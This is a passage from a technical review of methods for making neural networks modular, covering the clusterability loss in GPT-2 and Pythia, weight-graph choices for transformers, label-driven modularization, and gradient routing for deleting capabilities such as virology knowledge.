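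However, the counts should multiply, because a pattern for the whole layer consists of one pattern from each cluster, and patterns from independent clusters can combine freely. The maximum is therefore $2^{n_1} \times \dots \times 2^{n_k}$, the same as for a layer without clusters.

A small example confirms this. Suppose one cluster has two neurons that read only $x_1$ and become active above 1 and above 2, and a second cluster has two neurons that do the same for $x_2$. Each cluster divides its input into three intervals, so together they divide the plane into 3 × 3 = 9 regions, but the formula that adds the counts allows at most $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$.

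Clusters can still reduce the number of regions somewhat. If all four neurons could read both inputs, their boundaries could be four lines at different angles, which divide the plane into as many as 11 regions. With clusters, the maximum falls to 9 because each neuron can read fewer inputs. Separation does limit what a layer can compute, but much less than the argument implies.

### Counting features

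The second argument concerns features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that represent concepts. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if their directions need only be nearly at right angles. Golechha and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about preserving distances in fewer dimensions, to estimate that $n$ neurons can hold about $e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$ such directions, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. They leave out the constant $\varepsilon^2/8$ and argue that splitting the neurons into clusters of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$ reduces the number from $e^{n_1 + \dots + n_k}$ to $e^{n_1} + \dots + e^{n_k}$.

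Adding the clusters' counts gives the correct total as long as every feature lies entirely within a single cluster, because features in different clusters then use different neurons.

A block-diagonal matrix does not enforce that condition. If every block is invertible, the matrix can still produce any combination of pre-ReLU values across the layer's neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer could spread the feature "fur" over all four clusters. Each cluster would process its share, and the output layer would recombine them. The layer would still have room for as many nearly perpendicular directions as before.

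The estimate is also uninformative for networks this small. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 64 neurons, $e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$ is $e^2$, or about 7, but 64 neurons provide 64 directions exactly at right angles, one for each neuron. The lemma gives only a lower bound on the number of directions that fit, so a smaller bound for clustered layers does not prove that they have fewer features.

Golechha and colleagues hope that clusters will make features easier to find with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features at a time. They leave training sparse autoencoders on clustered networks to future work. That experiment could show directly whether features stay within clusters. For each learned direction, researchers could measure the largest share that lies in any one cluster, then compare the results with those from an ordinary network divided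 into the same blocks.

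## The clusterability loss in language models

Golechha and colleagues also applied their loss to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 small, EleutherAI's Pythia-70m and Google's Gemma-1B. All three are transformers, for which it is less obvious how to define the weight graph. In a perceptron, each layer's only input is the output of the layer before it, so edges between adjacent layers cover every connection. A transformer layer takes its input from the residual stream, a vector to which every earlier layer has added its output. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 coordinates for each position in the text. The twelfth layer receives the first layer's output as directly as it receives the eleventh's.

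Trained models use these long-range connections. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) used the weights to measure how well the output of each attention head and neuron matches what later heads and neurons read. The strongest links between heads in GPT-2 small spanned a median of five layers. Heads in the first layer matched those in the next seven layers worse than chance, but matched those in the last two layers well. A graph with edges only between adjacent layers would miss most of these links.

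### Three possible graphs

Golechha and colleagues draw a separate graph for each weight matrix. For the matrix that leads into one of GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers, the nodes are the residual stream's 768 coordinates on one side and the layer's 3,072 neurons on the other. The clusterability score $C$ then applies unchanged.

Another option is to leave out the coordinates and connect heads and neurons directly. Let $W$ be the matrix with which one component writes to the stream, and $R$ the matrix with which a later component reads from it. The product $RW$ describes what can pass between them, and Wang scores it with a coupling coefficient:

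$$\kappa = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F} .$$

For two neurons, $R$ and $W$ are single vectors, and $\kappa$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. If the directions are random, $\kappa^2$ averages $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ coordinates. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. With random directions, about 14 of these pairs would have a coupling $\kappa$ of 0.2 or more, but Wang found 140,927.

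The coordinates can also be the nodes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) does this for models with 4,096 coordinates. It connects coordinates whose activations are correlated over 1,000 samples, keeps each coordinate's 20 strongest edges, and searches for communities at 64 points in the network. A graph built from weights instead would connect each coordinate to all the neurons that read from it or write to it.

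| Graph | Attention | Normalization | Skip connections | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per weight matrix | Outside the graph in the language-model experiments | No effect on the graph | No effect on the graph | One pass over the matrix, which has 2.4 million weights in GPT-2 small |
| Heads and neurons | Three possible edges per pair of heads | Cancels, apart from learned scale factors | Allow edges between any two layers | 15 seconds for GPT-2 small, 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B |
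| Coordinates, by activation | Already reflected in the activations | Already reflected in the activations | Already reflected in the activations | 8.4 million correlations at each of 64 points, plus running the model |

A pair of heads has three possible edges because the later head reads the stream to form queries, keys and values, and the earlier head can influence each of these. The later head compares a query from one position with keys from other positions, then copies values from the positions that match. The weights alone do not determine which positions match, since that also depends on the text.

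Normalization layers rescale the stream before it enters each block. Filan and colleagues could include batch normalization in their graphs because its scale is fixed after training. A transformer divides each vector by a measure of that vector's size, which differs from word to word. This division does not affect $\kappa$, because multiplying $R$ or $W$ by a number leaves the ratio unchanged.

Wang's graph takes seconds to compute, but a training penalty would need it at every step. At 15 seconds a step, 2,500 steps would take more than ten hours, even without gradients. With fixed clusters, there is a shortcut. Wang shows that $\kappa^2$ is the trace of a product of two matrices, one for the reader and one for the writer. The total squared coupling from the writers in cluster $b$ to the readers in cluster $a$ is therefore

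$$\sum_{i \in a,\; j \in b} \kappa_{ij}^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(G_a H_b), \qquad G_a = \sum_{i \in a} \frac{R_i^{\top} R_i}{\|R_i\|_F^2}, \qquad H_b = \sum_{j \in b} \frac{W_j W_j^{\top}}{\|W_j\|_F^2} .$$

For GPT-2 small's neurons, this takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as scoring every pair. No one appears to have published a language model trained with such a penalty.

### Rotating the residual stream

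The coordinates of the stream are to some extent arbitrary, which is a problem for graphs that use them as nodes. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and two neurons read one each, so their weight matrix is the identity and $C = 1$. Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees and change the neurons' weights to undo the rotation:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x \to Qx, \qquad I \to I Q^{\top} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

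The neurons still receive $Q^{\top} Q x = x$, so they compute the same thing as before. But all four squared weights are now 0.5, which lowers $C$ to 0.5, the value expected by chance, and raises the n-cut from 0 to 1. Both scores are now the same as they would be for thoroughly mixed neurons.

The rest of the network can adapt in the same way. *ARO* (2026) describes the general rule, which is to multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by the rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse. This includes the matrices that turn words into vectors and back. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) works through attention, where the queries and keys still match to the same degree, and the skip connection, which adds two vectors that have been rotated in the same way.

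A network could reverse the change in the example and raise $C$ from 0.5 to 1 without separating anything. The need for all layers to share one rotation limits this. If one layer reads through the identity and another through a 45-degree rotation, no rotation of the stream gives both a score of 1. The best total comes from rotating halfway, by 22.5 degrees, which gives each layer 0.854.

$\kappa$ does not have this problem, because the rotation cancels in the product $(RQ^{\top})(QW) = RW$. If fine-tuning raised $C$ only by rotating the stream, the couplings between neurons would stay the same, so comparing them before and after training would show how much of a rise in $C$ was not due to rotation. Golechha and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

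Whether a model allows these rotations depends on its normalization layers. RMSNorm, which is common in recent models, divides each vector by its root mean square. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. Any learned scale factors must first be multiplied into the neighbouring weight matrices.

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. LayerNorm still allows rotations that leave that direction fixed, so 767 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions can rotate freely. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to remove the remaining restriction by writing LayerNorm as

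$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\, \frac{Mx}{\|Mx\|} + \beta, \qquad M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} .$$

The matrices that write to the stream can absorb $M$, which subtracts the mean. The matrices and biases that read from the stream can absorb the learned scale $\alpha$ and offset $\beta$. Only a division by length remains, and it allows any rotation. The two-coordinate example needs either RMSNorm or this rewriting, because plain LayerNorm would leave it only one dimension.

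*QuaRot* assumes that normalization comes before each block. Gemma-1B is probably the Gemma 3 model of that size, which also normalizes each block's output and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. There is no matrix directly after this scale to absorb it, so most rotations would change what the model computes.

Attention heads have a similar internal freedom. A head's value and output matrices affect the model only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices are equivalent (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*). A score for either matrix is meaningful only if each cluster consists of whole heads. GPT-2 small has twelve heads of 64 dimensions, so four equal clusters would contain three heads each, but eight would cut some heads in half.

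### Separation in GPT-2 and Pythia

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned both models on part of a Wikipedia dataset. They applied the clusterability loss to the matrices that lead into and out of the feed-forward layers, and left clustering the attention heads to future work.

For GPT-2 small, they first looked for the highest $C$ that each matrix could reach on its own, training with the loss until $C$ stopped rising or performance began to fall. In every layer except the first, the input matrix reached a higher $C$ than the output matrix. These maximums were found separately, so the model may not be able to reach them all at once.

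They then trained the input matrices of all twelve layers together. These matrices contain 28 million of the model's 124 million parameters. To avoid overfitting, they tested the model saved after the first epoch, and compared it with one fine-tuned for just as long without the clusterability loss.

The effect on performance is hard to judge. The published curve shows loss on the training text, so it would not reveal overfitting, which appears in the loss on new text. Its axis runs from 0 to 1, but GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3 on Wikipedia articles, so the plotted values are probably on a different scale. The curve is therefore weak support for Golechha and colleagues' claim that performance did not decrease.

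The results for Pythia-70m are more precise. The table gives $C$ before and after two epochs of fine-tuning for different numbers of clusters. The last column estimates how much absolute weight still crosses between clusters, using the same assumptions as for the 64×64 matrix in the previous section.

| Clusters | $C$ expected by chance | $C$ before | $C$ after | Estimated share of absolute weight that crosses |
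|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

The loss moves most of a pretrained language model's squared weight into the chosen blocks within two epochs. When the number of clusters increases from two to eight, $C$ falls by less than 0.04, but the estimated share of crossing weight more than triples.

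The starting value for two clusters is 0.601, far above the 0.5 expected by chance for arbitrary blocks. All the other starting values are within about 0.01 of chance. Random variation can't explain the gap, because each feed-forward matrix in Pythia-70m has about a million weights. The 0.601 may come from clusters found by an algorithm.

The table also leaves out the language-modelling loss, so we cannot tell whether eight clusters hurt the model's performance more than two, or whether either hurt it at all.

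### What the on and off tests measured

Golechha and colleagues tested GPT-2's clusters by switching them on and off, as they had done with image classifiers. For the on test, which keeps only one of the four clusters active, they counted how many clusters mattered to each prediction, using up to 1,000 samples, but their descriptions of this count conflict.

The main text and the chart's caption define $N$ as the number of clusters a correct prediction needs. Most samples needed only one or two clusters in the clustered model, while a large fraction needed three or four in the ordinary model. The step-by-step procedure in an appendix instead defines $N$ as the number of clusters that fail to produce the right answer on their own.

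| $N$ | Meaning according to the main text | Meaning according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prediction needs one cluster | Any of three clusters is enough on its own |
| 2 | The prediction needs two clusters | Either of two clusters is enough on its own |
| 3 | The prediction needs three clusters | Exactly one cluster is enough on its own |
| 4 | The prediction needs all four clusters | No cluster is enough on its own |

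The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about specialization. If each cluster handled different text, we would expect exactly one cluster to be enough for many samples, which would have $N = 3$ under the appendix's definition. The clustered model instead had more samples with $N = 1$, where any one of three clusters was enough. This suggests that the clusters are interchangeable, but under the main text's definition the same result would suggest specialization.

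Another appendix reports that about 30 per cent of samples in the ordinary model rely on all four clusters, compared with about 1 per cent in the clustered model. If these numbers come from the step-by-step procedure, they show only that no single cluster was enough for those samples, and two might have been enough rather than all four. The off test, which switches off one cluster at a time, showed a smaller difference of about 10 percentage points.

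The appendix's definition is safer because it describes exactly what the researchers did. By that definition, the clustered model was more likely than the ordinary one to stay correct when only one cluster was on. It is less certain that the remaining cluster was responsible. Zeroing part of a feed-forward layer leaves everything else in the residual stream intact, so the model may have predicted the word without that layer. Researchers could test this by switching off all four clusters. If the predictions stayed correct, the layer was not needed for them, and it would be misleading to call any one cluster sufficient.

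The chart also has no bar for $N = 0$, where every cluster is enough on its own. Those samples would be the clearest sign that the clusters are redundant or that the layer does not matter. The procedure includes only samples that the intact model predicts correctly, which may differ between the two models.

In February 2025, Golechha and colleagues presented these results as evidence of task specialization. In their July revision, they added tests on chemistry questions, grouped by meaning at two levels of detail, and concluded that clustered models do not specialize more than ordinary ones. They also tested Gemma-1B on chemistry questions with four clusters, and its results were worse than those for the smaller models. Since Gemma differs from GPT-2 in size, architecture and data, the comparison does not show which of these caused the worse results.

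### Why clusters in different layers still mix

The loss adds up a separate score for each matrix, and no term compares clusters across matrices. With four contiguous blocks, clusters with the same number at least read mainly from the same coordinates in every layer of GPT-2 small (coordinates 1 to 192 for the first cluster). But in the joint run, only the input matrices had to separate, so the neurons could still write to any coordinate.

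Suppose a share $p$ of the squared weight in one layer's output matrix stays inside the clusters, and a share $q$ of that in the next layer's input matrix. If the signs of the weights are random and crossing weight spreads evenly over $k$ clusters, the share that stays in the same cluster through both matrices is

$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{k-1} .$$

With four clusters, an input matrix at $q = 0.97$ and an output matrix at the chance value $p = 0.25$ give a combined share of 0.25. The connection between the two layers' neurons is then no more clustered than chance, no matter how high the input matrix's score is. If both matrices reach 0.97, the combined share is 0.94.

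Attention could still mix the clusters even if every feed-forward matrix were perfectly separated. The attention matrices between successive feed-forward layers can read from and write to all four blocks of coordinates. A head can therefore copy information that the first cluster wrote at one word into the third cluster's block at a later word. Kerce and Fox's block-diagonal attention, described earlier, prevents this copying, but channels can still influence each other in other ways.

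### Cluster structure without a weight penalty

Wang's graph shows that groups can extend across layers even in an ordinary model. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible links between GPT-2 small's heads and used the Louvain algorithm to find five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. Their modularity $Q$ is 0.283, which is weak evidence by itself, because a search would find a $Q$ of roughly 0.2 or more even in a random graph of similar size and density.

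The ablation is more convincing. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which help it copy a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Wang replaced the output of these 30 heads with its average and measured how much better the model predicted a block of random words the second time it appeared than the first. Replacing these outputs reduced this advantage by 94.7 per cent, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing only the outputs of the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8 per cent, so other heads in the community evidently contribute.

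Similar experiments on five other models gave the same result. However, Wang chose this community because he already knew what the induction heads did, and he did not determine what the other four do. The test shows that the model needs these heads to copy, but they might also do other things, or be unable to copy without the rest of the network.

Other researchers look for groups in activations. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into ten groups and pairs each with a set of texts that activate it. A chart of the average activations is roughly block-diagonal. Some of this pattern is expected because the algorithm searches for such pairs. The weights may still connect the groups densely.

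The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes sparse weights among methods that act during training. Transformers trained with very few nonzero weights develop small circuits that people can understand, but they lose some capability and run inefficiently on current hardware. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee separate clusters, as the block-sparse speech recognizers showed.

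The noise-based penalty in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* has so far produced clusters only on small artificial tasks. The number of training examples needed to find the clusters grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To separate two parts of a task, a network has to learn from the data which inputs do not affect which outputs. If the same growth applied to language, where inputs are numerous and rarely independent, this kind of penalty would be hard to scale.

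In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) avoid that problem by labelling every training example with its domain, such as law or mathematics. They divide the weights into groups, one for each attention head and each block of feed-forward neurons, and give each group soft memberships in a shared module and in one module per domain. A group moves towards the shared module if different domains would change its weights in similar directions, and towards one domain's module if that domain's gradient is large and differs from the others.

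A group's memberships determine which examples train it. Suppose two domains are equally common and have gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$. A group that belongs half to the shared module and half to the first domain's module receives $\frac{1}{2}G_1 + \frac{1}{4}G_2$, so the second domain has half as much influence on it as the first.

Meng and colleagues tested CORTEX on models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It had the highest accuracy on all six of their artificial tasks and was competitive on real text. But no part of the method weakens the connections between modules, and the model always runs with all its weights. CORTEX aims instead for modules that specialize, and the specialization comes from the labels. Golechha and colleagues got separated clusters, but those clusters did not specialize.

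## Training with labels that say what each part should do

The clusterability loss does not control which cluster does what. Researchers can instead label each training example by class or subject and train a chosen part of the network for each label. These methods control either which neurons an example activates or which weights it updates, and they mostly leave the weights between parts unconstrained.

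### Separating the neurons that different classes use

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, borrow two terms from software engineering. A well-designed program has high cohesion, which means that closely related code stays together, and low coupling, which means that its parts have little in common. For image classifiers, they measure both from the sets of convolution kernels (here, the weights that produce one output channel) that a network uses for different images. The overlap of two sets is their Jaccard index:

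$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

Cohesion is the average overlap between the kernel sets of two images from the same class. Coupling is the average overlap between the kernel sets of two whole classes. If one picture of a dog uses kernels 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four kernels used, so their overlap is 0.5.

To determine which kernels an image uses, they attach a mask generator to every convolutional layer. This small extra layer takes the average of each input channel and produces a number from 0 up to 1 for each kernel, which then multiplies the kernel's output. Kernels with a value of 0 have no effect on that image. Sets change in jumps, so the Jaccard index has no useful gradient, and the loss compares the masks by cosine similarity instead:

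$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \alpha\,\big(1 - \overline{\cos}_{\text{same}}\big) + \beta\,\overline{\cos}_{\text{different}} ,$$

where the two averages run over pairs of images from the same class and from different classes. After training, each class gets a module made of the kernels that more than 90 per cent of its training images use. Modules can share kernels, whereas the clusters in earlier sections never overlap.

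Qi and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On average, a module kept 20.5 per cent of the kernels, with a cohesion of 0.96 and a coupling of 0.24, and accuracy fell from 94.3 to 93.3 per cent. The training mainly lowered the coupling. High cohesion alone means little, because an ordinary network uses most of its kernels for every image and so has high cohesion too.

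Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, remove the mask generators and compare the neurons' activations directly. Their method, MODA, has three objectives:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\big(1 - \overline{\cos}_{\text{same}}\big)}_{\text{affinity}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\overline{\cos}_{\text{different}}}_{\text{dispersion}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\overline{\|y\|_1}}_{\text{compactness}} .$$

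Here $y$ is the vector of activations in a layer, and the cosines compare these vectors. Affinity makes images of the same class activate similar neurons, and dispersion makes images of different classes activate different ones. Compactness pushes activations towards zero, which helps because a faint activation hardly changes a cosine but still counts as using the neuron. Adding compactness made modules 17.8 per cent smaller on average. MODA also covers fully connected layers, which the mask generators leave out.

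The table gives Ngo and colleagues' results for both methods with VGG-16. They measured reuse accuracy by combining the modules for some classes into a smaller classifier, without retraining, and averaging the accuracy over many choices of classes. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so these values can exceed the accuracy on all classes. Module size and overlap are given as shares of the original network's weights.

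| Data | Method | Accuracy on all classes | Reuse accuracy | Module size | Overlap of two modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 92.6% | 95.2% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Modularizing while training | 90.6% | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MODA | 91.9% | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 69.5% | 78.2% | | |
| CIFAR-100 | Modularizing while training | 62.5% | 6.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
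| CIFAR-100 | MODA | 70.1% | 78.2% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The introduction to the MODA paper mentions an accuracy drop of over 40 per cent when modules from modularizing while training are recombined. MODA's own drop on CIFAR-10 was 0.7 points. The comparison is harsh, because Qi and colleagues intended their modules to be retrained after recombination. They add a new output layer and fine-tune the combined modules for about five epochs, after which accuracy is on average only 0.8 points below the original network's. The drop does show that the modules cannot perform their function without this retraining.

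Modularizing while training produces these large modules because it copies the fully connected layers into every module, and those layers contain 56 per cent of the weights in this VGG-16.

MODA's modules are small, but they share many of their weights. On CIFAR-10, each module has 2.7 per cent of the network's weights and two modules share 1.4 per cent, so about half of each module also belongs to the other. Nearly all the sharing is in early layers, as in SplitNet's trunk. The overlap exceeds 99 per cent of a layer's weights in the first three convolutional layers and is below 0.15 per cent in the last three. On 100 dog breeds from ImageNet, VGG-16 modules had 7.9 per cent of the weights and shared 7.4 per cent. MODA seems to have found one small network that serves all the breeds, with few weights specific to any of them. With ResNet-18, the modules for the same breeds kept 99 per cent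 of the weights, so there was almost no separation.

None of these objectives requires small weights between modules. Consider the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

followed by ReLU, with cats activating only $x_1$ and dogs only $x_2$. A cat then activates only $y_1$ and a dog only $y_2$, which is perfect for affinity and dispersion. But the clusterability score is 0.5 and the n-cut is 1, the values for a network with no clusters. The negative weights even help, since they let evidence for a dog suppress the neuron for cats. If we delete $x_2$ and $y_2$, the response to clear pictures of cats stays the same. It changes only for inputs that activate both $x_1$ and $x_2$, such as a picture with both animals.

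### Routing gradients to a chosen region

Language models have no fixed list of classes, but their developers may know of a few subjects that they want to be able to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reserve part of a network for such a subject and let labelled examples of it update only that part. The loss and the forward pass stay the same, and only the gradients change. Backpropagation computes the gradient at each node $v$ of the computation from the nodes $u$ that use its output. Gradient routing multiplies every step by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the example $z$:

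$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v} .$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A value of 0 blocks the gradient, so the example can't update upstream weights through that path. After training, deleting the reserved region should remove what it learned.

Their largest test used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed the gradients for predicting them to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text, and tried to restore the knowledge by training on two texts from WMDP-bio, a collection about potentially hazardous biology. The table gives the increase in loss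 compared with the model before deletion.

| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| WMDP-bio, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone harmed the model's predictions on general text more than on biology texts, so the removal became selective only after the repair. The final increases correspond to perplexity rises of about 20 per cent on the biology texts and 3 per cent on general text. The model evidently still kept much of its ability to predict biology texts. The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the labelled words.

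### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation also alters the gradients of everything upstream, and the weights that read from that neuron can still learn. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It treats examples differently depending on their labels:

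| Example | Active in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as anything else | Everything except the reserved weights | Everything except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The second row prepares the network for the deletion, because it has already practised working without the reserved weights.

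They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general topics, selective gradient masking left a higher loss on biology than either filter. It needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

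The masked model needed 350 steps of training on biology to match the original model's performance on the subject, as did the strictly filtered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a method for unlearning after training, needed only 50. This is good evidence that the reserved weights had held most of the masked model's knowledge of biology.

### How unlabelled examples are absorbed

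Masking could beat filtering because Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, and articles on other subjects also contain biology. A filter leaves these passages in the training data, and the model learns biology from them. With masking, much of that knowledge still goes to the reserved region, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be $(r + f)\,x$, where $x$ marks a passage about biology and the correct output is $x$. Weight $f$ belongs to the reserved region and $r$ to the rest. A share $q$ of the biology examples has labels and updates only $f$, and the others update both weights. If both start at 0 and have the same learning rate, $r$ always grows $1 - q$ times as fast as $f$. Learning stops when they add up to 1, which gives

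$$r = \frac{1-q}{2-q} .$$

When half the examples have labels, $r$ ends at 1/3, so deleting $f$ removes two thirds of the skill. Filtering would discard the labelled examples and train $r$ alone on the other half, so $r$ would eventually reach 1. If the labelled examples come first, $f$ reaches 1. The unlabelled examples then produce no error, so $r$ stays at 0 and absorption is complete.

Real networks may concentrate learning further, because a neuron that already responds strongly to a subject also produces larger gradients for its outgoing weights. Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they turned off all masking, Spanish text still produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient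 size doesn't fully explain the separation.

They also measured how much knowledge of Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is very small.

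Absorption requires the reserved region to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which gives each type of data its own feed-forward layers and sends unlabelled text only through the general ones. Deleting the layers for one type of data failed to remove the skill whenever some labels were missing. In the two-weight model, DEMix's routing corresponds to setting $f$ to 0 for unlabelled examples, so $r$ has to learn the skill itself.

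### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach to several subjects that a developer can switch on for some users and off for others. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}) ,$$

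where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 otherwise. A text about virology activates the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. General text trains the core, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the core works in either case.

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general data, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. With complete labels, GRAM nearly matched separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. So did LoRA, which freezes a model trained on general data and trains small additional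 matrices for each subject. With good labels, it is therefore possible to get removable parts without routing.

The results diverged when half the training data had no labels. GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA (lower is better). The labels were missing at random, so unlabelled texts resembled labelled ones. But in practice, a classifier might miss one particular kind of virology text every time, and the module might never learn to respond to it. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues call such non-random errors an open question.

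In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. But this ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The tests measure loss on text rather than success at dangerous tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

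*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge more finely, by its source. It reports an average accuracy of 56.0 per cent on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary transformer of the same size, so the isolation did not measurably reduce accuracy on these benchmarks.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an unsuccessful attempt to confine memorized text to certain neurons by routing the gradients of repeated sequences to them and the gradients of all other text to the remaining neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even with all neurons in place, and removing the memorization neurons increased the loss further as training progressed. One likely reason is that, unlike in selective gradient masking and GRAM, the general neurons were never trained to work without the memorization neurons. The division was also stricter than in those methods,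 because no text could train both groups.

### What labels change

The label-free penalties need only the number and sizes of the clusters. Routing also requires a list of subjects before training starts, and labels for at least some examples. If a developer later discovers a dangerous capability that wasn't on the list, there is no region to delete for it. MODA and modularizing while training use the class labels that an image classifier needs anyway, but they can separate only the classes in the dataset.

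Labels can also be wrong. A penalty on weights does not use labels, so wrong ones affect it only indirectly, through the task loss. Under MODA, a cat labelled as a dog pulls the activations for cats and dogs together, though a few such images should have little effect on the averages. There are no published tests of how wrong labels affect MODA or modularizing while training. With routing, the reserved region can still absorb unlabelled virology text, but harmless text labelled as virology mainly trains that region, so deleting it may remove something useful.

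The weights connecting a routed region to the rest of the network can be as large as the task requires. In the Wikipedia model, the reserved neurons read from and wrote to the same residual stream as all the others, and nothing in the training shrank those connections, so the region would probably score poorly on the weight graph. Deleting a region works if the rest of the network can do without its output, and selective gradient masking trains for this directly. Weak connections would also make deletion safe for the rest of the network, but routing shows they are not necessary.

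Someone who wants to remove virology from a network trained with routing knows which neurons to delete, and relearning tests indicate how much of the capability is gone. With the clusterability loss, deleting one cluster should disturb the others less, but none of the clusters has to correspond to virology. If all four contain some virology knowledge, deleting one leaves what is in the other three. MODA identifies the neurons for each class, but the early ones also serve other classes and have to stay. Its published tests do not measure how quickly a network could relearn a removed class.

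Roland and colleagues point out that if an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method, including training with labels. For example, a model that is good at cell biology already has much of the knowledge that virology requires.

### Adding a clusterability penalty to routing

The two approaches could be combined. The label would determine which regions receive gradients from the task loss, while the clusterability term, which depends only on the weights, would act on all regions at every step. Roland and colleagues discuss the clusterability loss as an unsupervised alternative but do not add it to GRAM.

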